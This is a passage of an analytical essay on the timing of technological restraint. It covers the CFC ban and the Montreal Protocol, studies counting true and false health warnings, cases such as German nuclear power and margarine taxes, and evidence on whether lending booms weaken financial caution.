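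American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the science was settled, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He argues that they did so because they could easily picture skin cancer and the loss of a protective shield, and because giving up spray cans was no great hardship. Congress then amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the EPA act on a low level of proof, regulating any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger the public. In 1978 the agency banned CFC propellants in all but essential uses, and production of the aerosols fell by nearly 95%.

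Officials defended the ban by comparing what society would lose with what it might avoid. According to Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, Alexander Schmidt, head of the Food and Drug Administration, called it "a simple case of negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Russell Peterson, an environmental adviser to President Ford who had previously worked as a DuPont chemist for 26 years, said that chemicals "are not innocent until proven guilty".

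The ban fits the worked example well. Cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and manufacturers could replace the propellant with other gases or a pump. The United States, which used nearly half the world's CFCs, therefore acted on a theory to restrict the largest use, which was also the cheapest to replace, and left refrigerators and air conditioners alone. Canada and a few Nordic countries also restricted aerosols, but most of the world did not.

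### The lull

For several years after the ban, little else happened. Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980, and his administration was sceptical of new limits. The science also seemed less alarming than before. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 5% and 9% in 1982. That year, members of the American delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols in the 1970s if they had known what they had since learned.

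Waiting seemed reasonable because scientists did not expect noticeable ozone losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. Meanwhile, growth in other uses of CFCs offset the reduction from spray cans. Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer, told a Senate committee in 1981 that regulators could not avoid deciding under uncertainty and that waiting ten years would be costly.

Western European governments had mostly refused to copy the aerosol ban. Producers told them it would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and the public was fairly indifferent. Britain earned foreign currency from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. When the United States began to support an international aerosol ban in 1983, it was asking other countries to take on costs it had already borne. The talks reached a stalemate.

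The European refusal fits poorly with a simple version of the fourth explanation. Alternatives to CFC sprays were on sale in America, so European consumers could have given up the sprays nearly as easily as Americans had. But European producers would have lost sales. People who say restraint is too expensive may mean the cost to society or the cost to the firms that advise the government, and restraint can cost those firms a lot even when it costs society little.

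### The ozone hole and DuPont's change of position

In May 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone over Antarctica in the southern spring had fallen by about 40% between 1957 and 1984. Forecasters had not expected this, because their models left out reactions on the clouds that form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when sunlight returns.

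The ozone hole, soon as large as the United States, changed the politics because people could see it on a map. But scientists had not yet proved its cause. A team that went to Antarctica in late 1986 concluded only that chemistry involving man-made compounds "probably plays an important role".

DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1986 it supported an international freeze on CFC emissions but still maintained that CFCs posed no imminent hazard. In March 1988, after a NASA panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, the company promised to stop making them. Sunstein links the first shift to progress on safe substitutes, though he thinks the motives remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company cared about its reputation. It may also have expected to do better than foreign rivals in a market for replacements. DuPont urged that as many countries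 as possible join an agreement, so that production would not move to those outside it.

The price of acting may be hard to separate from the interests of producers. A company with a patented or hard-to-make substitute can gain from a ban on the old product, particularly if the substitute costs more and nobody would buy it otherwise. DuPont's position resembled that of General Motors in 1970, when GM's new catalytic converters gave it a reason to want lead out of petrol.

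In September 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. Later amendments, informed by regular expert assessments, turned the cuts into a complete phase-out.

### The cost-benefit figures

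Inside the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts and the Office of Management and Budget resisted them. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped to break the deadlock in 1987. It concluded that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, whether estimated by the industry or the EPA. Both the council and the EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165.

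In its fuller 1988 analysis, the EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, or 170 times as much. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

Sunstein argues that this kind of calculation explains American support for the treaty. Many environmental agreements face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country, like the individuals in Olson's account, does better by leaving the work to others. But the United States had so much to gain from saving the ozone layer that it would have benefited from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. In contrast, prominent studies suggested that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases, would have far greater costs than benefits for the United States. Sunstein does not endorse those studies,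 but he argues that American officials believed them, and that these beliefs explain why the country led one agreement and rejected the other.

Magraw (2008), the president of an environmental law centre, disputes the comparison. He argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion and how much more people must do to address it. His second point is a serious objection to treating the treaties as a natural experiment, but it is compatible with price mattering, because replacing a few families of chemicals is much cheaper than replacing most of the world's energy supply.

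The calculation also depended on how officials valued the distant future. Economists usually discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 2%, preventing a death in 2100 counts for about 11% as much as preventing one in 1987, but at 6% it counts for only about 0.1%. Sunstein acknowledges that the government's choice of a relatively low rate suggests some altruism towards future Americans. A higher rate would have made the estimated benefits much smaller, even if officials had accepted every scientific forecast. However, the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that they might still have done so at a higher rate.

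A more basic difficulty is that the United States began restricting CFCs before anyone could estimate the cost. According to Willi and colleagues, nobody made a credible cost-benefit analysis of phasing out CFCs in the 1970s, because the cost depended on replacements that were not yet known. The United States therefore banned CFC aerosols in 1978 without one. The later figures may explain why the Reagan administration agreed to deep cuts, but the ban came nine years before the treaty, when officials had little more than a theory and the knowledge that people could do without hair spray.

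### Whether the price fell by itself

The fourth explanation is most convincing about the order in which uses of CFCs disappeared. Spray cans went first because the CFCs in them were easy to replace, and refrigerators and air conditioners took longer. The explanation is less convincing if it implies that governments waited for engineers to finish developing substitutes, since much of that work followed the decision to restrain CFCs.

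HFC-134a, a refrigerant that contains no chlorine, eventually replaced CFC-12 in many cooling systems. Chemists developed and tested it in the 1970s, but no company produced it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. Few customers would have paid for a new refrigerant while the old one was cheap and legal. Earlier controls on aerosols had encouraged American producers to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from a treaty.

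Once the treaty existed, alternatives appeared quickly. In January 1988, after only one year of research, Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid, made from substances found in orchards and forests, that could replace half of the CFC-113 used as a solvent within a year. That May, American food packagers agreed to stop using CFC-12 within a year. By January 1989 car makers and their suppliers had equipment that halved the leakage when mechanics serviced air conditioners, and in December German manufacturers announced a way to halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam. Willi and colleagues conclude that the whole change cost so little that few consumers noticed it.

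In the worked example, the cost of a ban fell from 100 to 30 during ten years of waiting. If the cost falls only when firms expect a ban, a government that waits for it to fall may wait indefinitely. Firms have little reason to develop a substitute without a rule, and the government has a reason to postpone the rule until a substitute exists. A binding limit that takes effect at a future date can end this deadlock, because it gives firms both a market for the substitute and time to develop it.

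This explanation accounts less easily for lead and asbestos. Oil companies could have used alcohol instead of lead in the 1920s, and builders could buy glass fibre or mineral wool insulation by the late 1930s, more than thirty years before American asbestos use peaked. These alternatives were imperfect, and mineral wool could not be used in brake linings. But the prices of lead and asbestos left out the damage they caused. Such prices may predict quite well what a society will do, but they are a poor measure of whether it can afford restraint.

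### An earlier phase-out, and a world without the treaty

Willi and colleagues estimated how the thirteen-year delay affected the ozone layer by imagining that the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975. In their scenario, manufacturers remove 97% of the CFCs from aerosols at once, halve CFC use in insulating foam, and cut leaks through better servicing. HCFC-22, already in production, replaces a fifth of the refrigerant from 1980. The researchers broke down past production by use, estimated how long each kind of product held its CFCs before releasing them, and calculated how much chlorine would have reached the stratosphere.

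| | Middle latitudes | Polar regions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak level of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
| Return to the level used as a sign of recovery | About 20 years sooner | About 25 years sooner |

Even this early action would not have prevented the ozone hole, because too much CFC was already in the air, or in products that would leak it, when Molina and Rowland published. The peak over the poles would have been about as high as the actual level in 1985, when scientists reported the hole, though the hole would have been smaller and shallower than it became. Because CFCs trap heat, early action would also have avoided greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000.

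The scenario is a little optimistic about what was possible in the 1970s. Willi and colleagues describe it as using technology available at the time, but they support parts of it with inventions announced between 1988 and 1990, and assume that engineers could have made them a decade earlier if governments had asked. They also assume that developing countries, which accounted for less than 5% of use, would have switched at the same time as rich ones. But they leave emissions of several other ozone-destroying chemicals unchanged, so a broader phase-out could have achieved more. They say they do not consider the actual path unreasonable, given what people knew.

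In a 2009 simulation of a world without the treaty, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues let production of ozone-destroying chemicals grow by 3% a year, and two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. Using a later model, the EPA estimated that the fully implemented treaty would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States and about 1.6 million deaths from it, among health benefits worth $4.2 trillion between 1990 and 2165. Forecasts in the 1980s had put the number of deaths more than three times as high, but the treaty would have been justified even if they had been much further off.

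Together, the two sets of models suggest that the delay did lasting but limited damage, while never acting would have been disastrous. Defenders of waiting would hope for this outcome, but it was partly due to luck. The hole appeared decades before anyone expected serious losses, in a place where almost nobody lives, and scientists happened to be measuring ozone there. Farman (1990) wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem might be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

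### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, but the ozone layer is recovering far more slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 international scientific assessment projected a return to the ozone layer's 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

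The ozone hole's size varies with the weather, so a single year is a poor guide to its recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept a large area cold enough for ozone loss. The hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their levels in 2000.

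Some emissions continue under the treaty, which exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other products) because negotiators expected very little to escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) identifies industrial releases as a cause of slower recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade.

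## How rare restraint is, and how often warnings are wrong

All four explanations depend on the assumption that societies usually restrain dangerous technologies late. Leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs cannot establish this, because historians chose them after the warnings had proved right. Suppose a historian finds ten correct warnings that governments ignored for decades. Those ten would be most of the correct warnings if scientists issued twelve in that period, but only 1% if they issued a thousand, and the ten histories alone would not show which was true.

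Such histories also leave out the warnings that were wrong, and how common these are affects how readily a government should act. Acting on a typical warning is worthwhile, on average, if the damage this would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the warning is right, exceeds the loss from restraint. If half of all warnings are right, the damage must be more than twice the loss, and if only one in twenty is right, more than twenty times.

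### Measuring the delays

Even for the famous cases, the length of the delay depends on which dates one compares.

| | First credible warning | First binding restraint | General phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1924 (New York City, for about three years) | 1996 in the United States, 2021 worldwide for cars |
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931 (British dust rules) | 1999 in Britain, none worldwide |
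| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (American ban on most CFC sprays) | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in the rest |

The general phase-out took 74 years for leaded petrol in the United States, 101 years for asbestos in Britain and 22 years for CFCs in rich countries. The first binding restraint came after only two years for lead and four for CFCs. Measuring to that point makes both responses look fast, which is misleading for lead because New York's ban lapsed and national limits took another half century. But measuring to the final ban can make a response look too slow, since earlier limits may already have removed much of the harm, as they did with American petrol.

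The starting date is also debatable. If Bartrip is right that there was no compelling medical evidence on asbestos before the late 1920s, the delay should be counted from around 1930. Counted from then, the first rules took about one year instead of 33, and the general phase-out still took about 70 years.

### Public alarms from 1948 to 1971

Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* is the best-known attempt to count wrong warnings as well as right ones. Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, took 31 health warnings about technology from Edward Lawless's 1977 book of public controversies, including warnings about DDT, birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests and fluoride in drinking water. Using about thirty years of further research, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not.

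He then looked for signs that people could have used at the time to tell true warnings from false ones. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in Resources magazine, warnings more often proved true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the public was already worried about other health threats. The amount of hype made no difference, since journalists and campaigners had promoted true and false warnings equally hard.

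These signs might help a busy official decide what to read first. But Mazur found them in the same 31 cases they explain, and patterns found in so few cases often fail on new ones. The signs would have counted against Lucy Deane, who warned about asbestos as a government inspector, and Brooksley Born, who ran a government agency. Rachel Carson also fits them badly, as the review points out. She wrote about DDT as a journalist and citizen, for readers who remembered recent alarms over thalidomide, a drug that really was dangerous, and over weedkiller on cranberries.

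The proportion of valid warnings, 58%, is also imprecise. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of all health warnings, the true figure could plausibly lie between about 41% and 74%. But they are not a random sample, because Lawless collected alarms that had become public controversies. He would have missed warnings that regulators accepted without a fight and warnings that caused little stir, such as the early British ones about asbestos. A reviewer of Mazur's book in the journal *Choice* noted that nobody had made a comparable study of unheeded, unhyped warnings that later proved true.

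### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection invited industry representatives to submit examples of precaution that had turned out to be unnecessary. They received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction, mostly from a few books critical of regulation, including one by Wildavsky.

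Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action because it suspected a risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. They classed 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no government had regulated. In seven, the critics had considered only part of the danger, and in six, reducing one risk might increase another.

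Two of the four false alarms had nothing to do with restraining a technology. In 1971 the American government had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a severe return of a crop disease. In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably about as much again on lawsuits.

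The other two cases are closer to the subject. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research indicated that the mechanism doesn't matter in humans. American regulators also held back the irradiation of food, which kills bacteria, after some animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the evidence and found such food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner defend the original decisions as reasonable on the evidence of the time. That seems fair for saccharin, since nobody in 1977 could have known that the rats were a poor guide to its effects in humans.

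Louis Anthony Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought counting false alarms was an excellent idea but objected to how the researchers had classified the remaining cases. He said they had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measured facts, and statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proof of a cause. They had also treated the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why so few false alarms turned up.

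The test is also lopsided because it doesn't count a case as a false alarm when the evidence is unclear, and proving that something is harmless is very hard. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer. The rule about government action also excludes some warnings that were plainly wrong, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. No government restricted the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

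If all 11 unregulated alarms were wrong, the list contains 15 false warnings and 28 true ones, with the remaining cases unresolved or mixed. The false share of those 43 would be 35%, much closer to Mazur's 42% than to the 5% suggested by four out of 88. None of these percentages applies to warnings in general. Hansen and his colleagues started from cases that critics had already picked out as overreactions, much as the European Environment Agency had started from disasters. Verdicts on individual cases also differ, as with the cranberry alarm, which the review of Mazur's book calls false and Hansen and Tickner list as undecided.

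Even if one accepts Cox's objection, the study supports the narrower conclusion that an accusation of overreaction is weak evidence that one occurred. Critics had listed the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms.

### Restraint before large benefits

A count of warnings does not measure how often societies give up a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in technology law and AI governance, has been collecting cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked valuable. He puts the list at about 160 candidates, many of which need much more investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times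 as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common such decisions are. Weapons that were never built are easily forgotten, and later writers may assume that they would never have worked. But a list of this kind can also overcount. It includes electric cars, which lost ground in the early twentieth century partly, on Maas's account, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Poor batteries may be a better explanation. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, but nobody had decided to restrain the technology.

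To explain why restraint comes late, the timing of these cases matters more than their number. Most of the weapons and prototypes that Maas describes had produced no large benefit when people gave them up. Few firms or workers depended on them, and the public lost nothing it already had. All four explanations would predict that restraint is easier at that stage. Firearms in Japan are an exception, because armies had used them widely before the Tokugawa rulers restricted them for about 250 years. However, a government that has just won a civil war has its own reasons to disarm possible rivals.

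The research group AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group finds cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, so its cases are not a representative sample either. By late 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases. CFCs were among the candidates not yet investigated.

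One of the three is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates its possible benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that. Scientists and activist groups have stopped even small experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe, though that is hard to show without experiments. Another case is the challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but ethics boards rarely allow them. AI Impacts suggests this is because people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but seldom one who fails to approve something useful.

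In both cases, restraint came before anyone had benefited. The researchers also question how tempting these technologies were, because it is unclear who could have collected the gains. A vaccine maker, for example, would not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner. By Olson's logic, a benefit worth trillions but spread over the whole world may have weaker defenders than the far smaller profit General Motors expected from leaded petrol.

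### Nuclear power in Germany

The third case, nuclear power, is harder to reconcile with the premise, because Germany gave it up after decades of successful use. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) traces the opposition to a local protest against a plant at Wyhl, which grew into a national movement and helped produce the Green Party. Germany started building no new reactors after 1982. A government that included the Greens decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government reversed. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Merkel decided to close the plants. The last ones shut in April 2023.

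According to a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which AI Impacts cites, closing half of its nuclear plants cost Germany $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage. The closures also caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They saved about $0.2 billion a year in nuclear waste costs and accident risk. Even without counting the deaths, those savings would have to be 17 times larger to match the costs. But the savings figure depends on an estimate of the risk of a rare, severe accident, and someone who distrusts such estimates could reject it.

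Germany may have been able to abandon nuclear power because its benefits were large but hard to see. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, and nobody could name the people cleaner air had kept alive, while an accident was easy to imagine. But this explanation is suspiciously convenient, since one can describe almost any abandoned benefit as less visible than it seemed. It also doesn't explain why France, which had the same technology and the same news of the Fukushima accident, still gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

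The American case is less clearly one of restraint. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames increasingly strict safety rules, while Hansen and Tickner give more weight to inflation, higher borrowing costs and slower growth in demand. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had already postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun. Both accounts could be right, because a rule that delays construction by years is much more expensive when interest rates are high.

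### Supersonic flight over land

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 to protect the public from sonic booms (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). Opinion surveys had shown that people were worried about the noise (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). Concorde did not carry its first paying passengers until 1976, so American airlines had no profitable overland supersonic routes to defend when the ban began.

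In this case the harm was immediate and audible while the benefit was still only predicted, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. The case therefore gives little reason to expect societies to restrain a technology early when its harm is rare or delayed.

The ban may also have lasted too long. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise standard, and agreed with critics that the ban was "outdated and no longer appropriate". A limit on noise rather than speed might have encouraged manufacturers to develop quieter aircraft decades ago. Nobody can say how large the lost benefits were, because no airline ever flew the routes the ban prevented.

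### Incumbents who block a rival

Societies have also restrained technologies whose benefits were obvious, when those benefits threatened an established group. Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation policy, described several such conflicts in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). One concerned margarine, a butter substitute that shoppers could see was cheaper. American dairy interests won a federal tax on it in 1886, and many states forbade manufacturers to colour it yellow. The federal tax lasted until 1950.

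The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers before the Industrial Revolution often blocked machines that would replace workers, because they feared unrest. In a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting machine in 1589 out of concern for hand knitters. Frey thinks Britain industrialised first partly because its government came to side with the inventors. In 1812 Parliament made breaking knitting frames punishable by death.

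These conflicts fit Olson's account of organised interests, except that here the organised interests favoured restraint. Butter producers had a large, concentrated stake in restricting margarine, while each margarine buyer lost only a few cents. General Motors similarly helped to remove lead from petrol once lead threatened its catalytic converters. Societies can restrain a technology with visible benefits when an organised group expects to lose from it, so the claim that they rarely do is too broad. People who will fall ill in thirty years, or who might lose their savings in a crash, seldom form such a group.

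Protectionist bans also make caution harder to measure. Dairy producers called margarine unhealthy as well as unfair, so a researcher who counted safety rules would mistake some protectionist rules for caution.

### What data would settle the question

A better count would begin with a random sample. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) show how to draw one in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, though their question was which of the two is more cautious. They compiled 403 lists of risks from 252 sources, which yielded 2,878 distinct risks after they removed duplicates and risks from other regions. They then drew 100 at random and scored how strictly each side had regulated them in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference. Earlier writers, working from prominent cases, had disagreed about whether Europe or the United States was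 more cautious.

We cannot tell from their scores whether restraint came late, because a risk that Europe and the United States both neglected would score the same as one that both handled well. Most of the lists also came from academic studies of what people worry about, so a hazard that worried nobody would probably be missing.

To measure delay, researchers could start with technologies instead of known risks, perhaps a random sample of products that went on sale between 1900 and 1980. For each year, they would record each product's sales, jobs and profits, every warning they could find, and every binding rule and who had asked for it. A separate panel that did not know what governments had done would judge from present evidence whether each warning was right. The results would show how often warnings are right, how often governments restrain harmless products, and whether restraint after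 a correct warning takes longer when the visible benefits are large.

The sample would have to be large, possibly thousands of products. Suppose governments act within ten years on 40% of correct warnings about technologies with small benefits, but on only 20% where benefits are large. Researchers would need about 80 correct warnings in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, and most products probably never attract a correct warning. Hammitt and his colleagues needed about two years and a sizeable team to compile their list and score 100 risks.

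Early restraint would still leave gaps in the evidence about a warning. Countries that used the technology can fill some of them. France's reactors, for example, show what Germany might have gained or risked by keeping its own. But if every country gives up a technology before using it, the panel may be unable to judge whether the warning was right.

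## Whether booms weaken caution and disasters restore it

Booms and carelessness often appear together, but the cause is unclear. Prosperity may make people careless, as in Minsky's theory and the neglected-risk models, or careless lending may create the boom. Low interest rates, weak rules or another factor could also cause both. Finance is the best place to test these explanations because economists have records of lending, share prices and banking crises going back a century or more.

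### Bank shares in lending booms

A share price can show whether investors expect trouble. Suppose a bank share will be worth 110 next year, or 50 if there is a crash, and investors want an average return of 5%. If the chance of a crash is 5%, they should pay about 102. If a lending boom raises the chance to 15%, they should pay only about 96. Investors who notice the danger and pay 96 still earn 5% on average, while those who keep paying 102 lose about 1%.

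*Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (Baron and Xiong, 2017) applied this reasoning to 20 rich countries between 1920 and 2012. It measured a boom by how much bank lending had grown relative to the economy over the previous three years, and defined a crash as a fall of more than 30% in a country's bank shares within one quarter. The average chance of a crash within the next three years was 19.3%, and lending growth one standard deviation above normal raised it by 5.4 percentage points. Shareholders should have earned more for the extra risk, but they earned 11.4 percentage points less over those three years.

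After the largest booms, those in the top 5% by a country's own past standards, bank shares did 37.3% worse than a safe investment over three years, measured in log returns, or about 31% worse in ordinary terms. The estimate comes from only 19 observations, some of them from the same international crises. Counting each historical episode once shrinks the average to −18.0%. It was −17.4% for 1950–2003, which excludes both the Depression and the 2008 crisis. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, but an investor in the 1950s or early 1960s who looked back over the previous twenty years would have found gains after large lending booms.

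A greater appetite for risk cannot easily explain these losses. It might lead investors to accept a small reward for holding bank shares, but not an expected loss when they could buy safe government debt. Expected bailouts are a better rival explanation, since shareholders who count on a rescue have reason to pay more. But if rescues come as often as expected, they should make up for the higher price and leave average returns normal. Governments also tend to protect depositors and other lenders more than shareholders, which is one reason Baron and Xiong studied shares. Bailouts can explain the losses only if investors expected too many of them or the sample contains unusually few. The second is hard to exclude because there were so few large booms.

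Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, are harder to interpret. *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023) cites Krishnamurthy and Muir's finding that spreads were about 25% below average in the years before financial crises. Lenders may have overlooked the danger or expected governments to cover their losses.

### What bankers believed

Perhaps bankers see the danger and lend anyway. In the model in *Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2019), government insurance lets banks borrow cheaply from depositors. In good times this privilege is valuable, so banks avoid risks that could lose them their licence. As conditions worsen, the privilege loses value, and banks gamble more because the insurer will bear much of the loss. Lending can therefore surge before a crisis even if every banker has forecast correctly.

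The model fits some facts about 2008. The share of Americans who said in a consumer survey that it was a bad time to buy a house peaked in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. All 12 of the large bank groups the researchers examined bought back their own shares before the crisis, which left them with less capital to absorb losses. But a bank that saw no danger might have done the same. Investors in the model also price risk correctly, so the model does not explain why bank shareholders would accept predictable losses. Gomes and colleagues regard their account and the neglected-risk account as complementary, and *Financial policy in an exuberant world* (Walther, 2019) combines bad incentives and exuberance in a single theory of bank regulation.

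How bankers invested their own money suggests that they neglected the risk of a crash. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) found that people who worked in mortgage securitisation bought second homes more aggressively during the housing bubble than comparison groups did, and lost more as a result. They would have been unlikely to do this if they had privately expected a crash.

Parija and Mathur's *Banking with Overreaction* provides evidence that good times change beliefs. They studied the money that American banks set aside for bad loans, which roughly indicates the losses the banks expect. Banks reacted too strongly to their recent losses, so after a period of low losses they expected too few, lent more, and later had more bad loans. The measure is imperfect because managers can also adjust these reserves to make profits look steadier, but it comes closer than share prices to showing caution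 weakening inside a bank.

### Long periods of calm

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm comes before crises. They compared the yearly volatility of share prices in 60 countries, going back to 1800 for Britain and the United States, with the dates of 259 banking crises. A long period of volatility below the country's own trend predicted a crisis, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest after five years of calm, when a 1% fall in volatility below trend raised the probability of a crisis by 1.01%. Lending and bank borrowing also increased after calm periods in shorter datasets, which started in the 1960s and 1980s.

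This order of events fits Minsky's theory, but we can't tell from it what anyone was thinking. Many banks limit their holdings with formulas based on recent volatility. Suppose a bank allows itself to lose no more than $10 million if prices fall by two standard deviations. It can hold $25 million of assets when volatility is 20%, and $50 million when volatility is 10%. A long calm that halved volatility would let the bank double its holdings even if none of its managers had changed their minds about the danger.

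### Whether anyone could have known

Missing a crisis is neglect only if someone could have seen it coming. Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, the three officials who led the American response in 2008, all consider crises largely unpredictable. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues disagree in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022). Using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, they identified "red zone" years, in which three-year debt growth was in the top fifth of the sample and three-year growth in share or house prices was in the top third.

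When business debt and share prices had both risen this fast, a crisis began within three years in 45% of cases. For household debt and house prices, the figure was 37%. In normal times it was about 7%. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. The results were similar when the researchers set the thresholds using only data available at the time.

The signals still missed 36% of crises, and more than half of the alarms were false. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more crises, as the figures for business debt show.

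| Share of crises the signal catches | Share of alarms that a crisis follows |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% (the standard red zone) | 45% |
| 80% | 21% |

Economic growth after false alarms was close to normal, which Greenwood and colleagues take as a hint that false alarms cost little. This evidence is weak, because the cost of a false alarm comes mainly from unnecessary restraint, and the growth figures do not show what would have happened if governments had acted on every alarm. They argue more convincingly that never acting makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

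The predictability of crises makes it harder to claim that nobody had the information. It does not by itself prove that bankers neglected the risk, since a banker who knows the chance of a crisis is 45% may still lend if somebody else will pay for the losses.

### Richer societies buy more safety

There is also good reason to expect prosperity to make people more cautious. In "Life and Growth" (2016), the economist Charles Jones points out that as people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while an extra year of life lets them enjoy everything they already have. Their willingness to pay for safety can therefore rise faster than their income.

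Suppose a person who consumes *c* in a year has well-being *u*(*c*) = 5 − 1/*c*. One more unit of consumption adds 1/*c*², so a year of life is worth *u*(*c*) divided by 1/*c*², or 5*c*² − *c* units of consumption. That is 4 units at *c* = 1 and 18 units if consumption doubles, four and a half times as much. In some versions of Jones's model, a society of such people eventually devotes so much to safety that its consumption hardly grows. The effect is weaker if the value of extra consumption declines more slowly.

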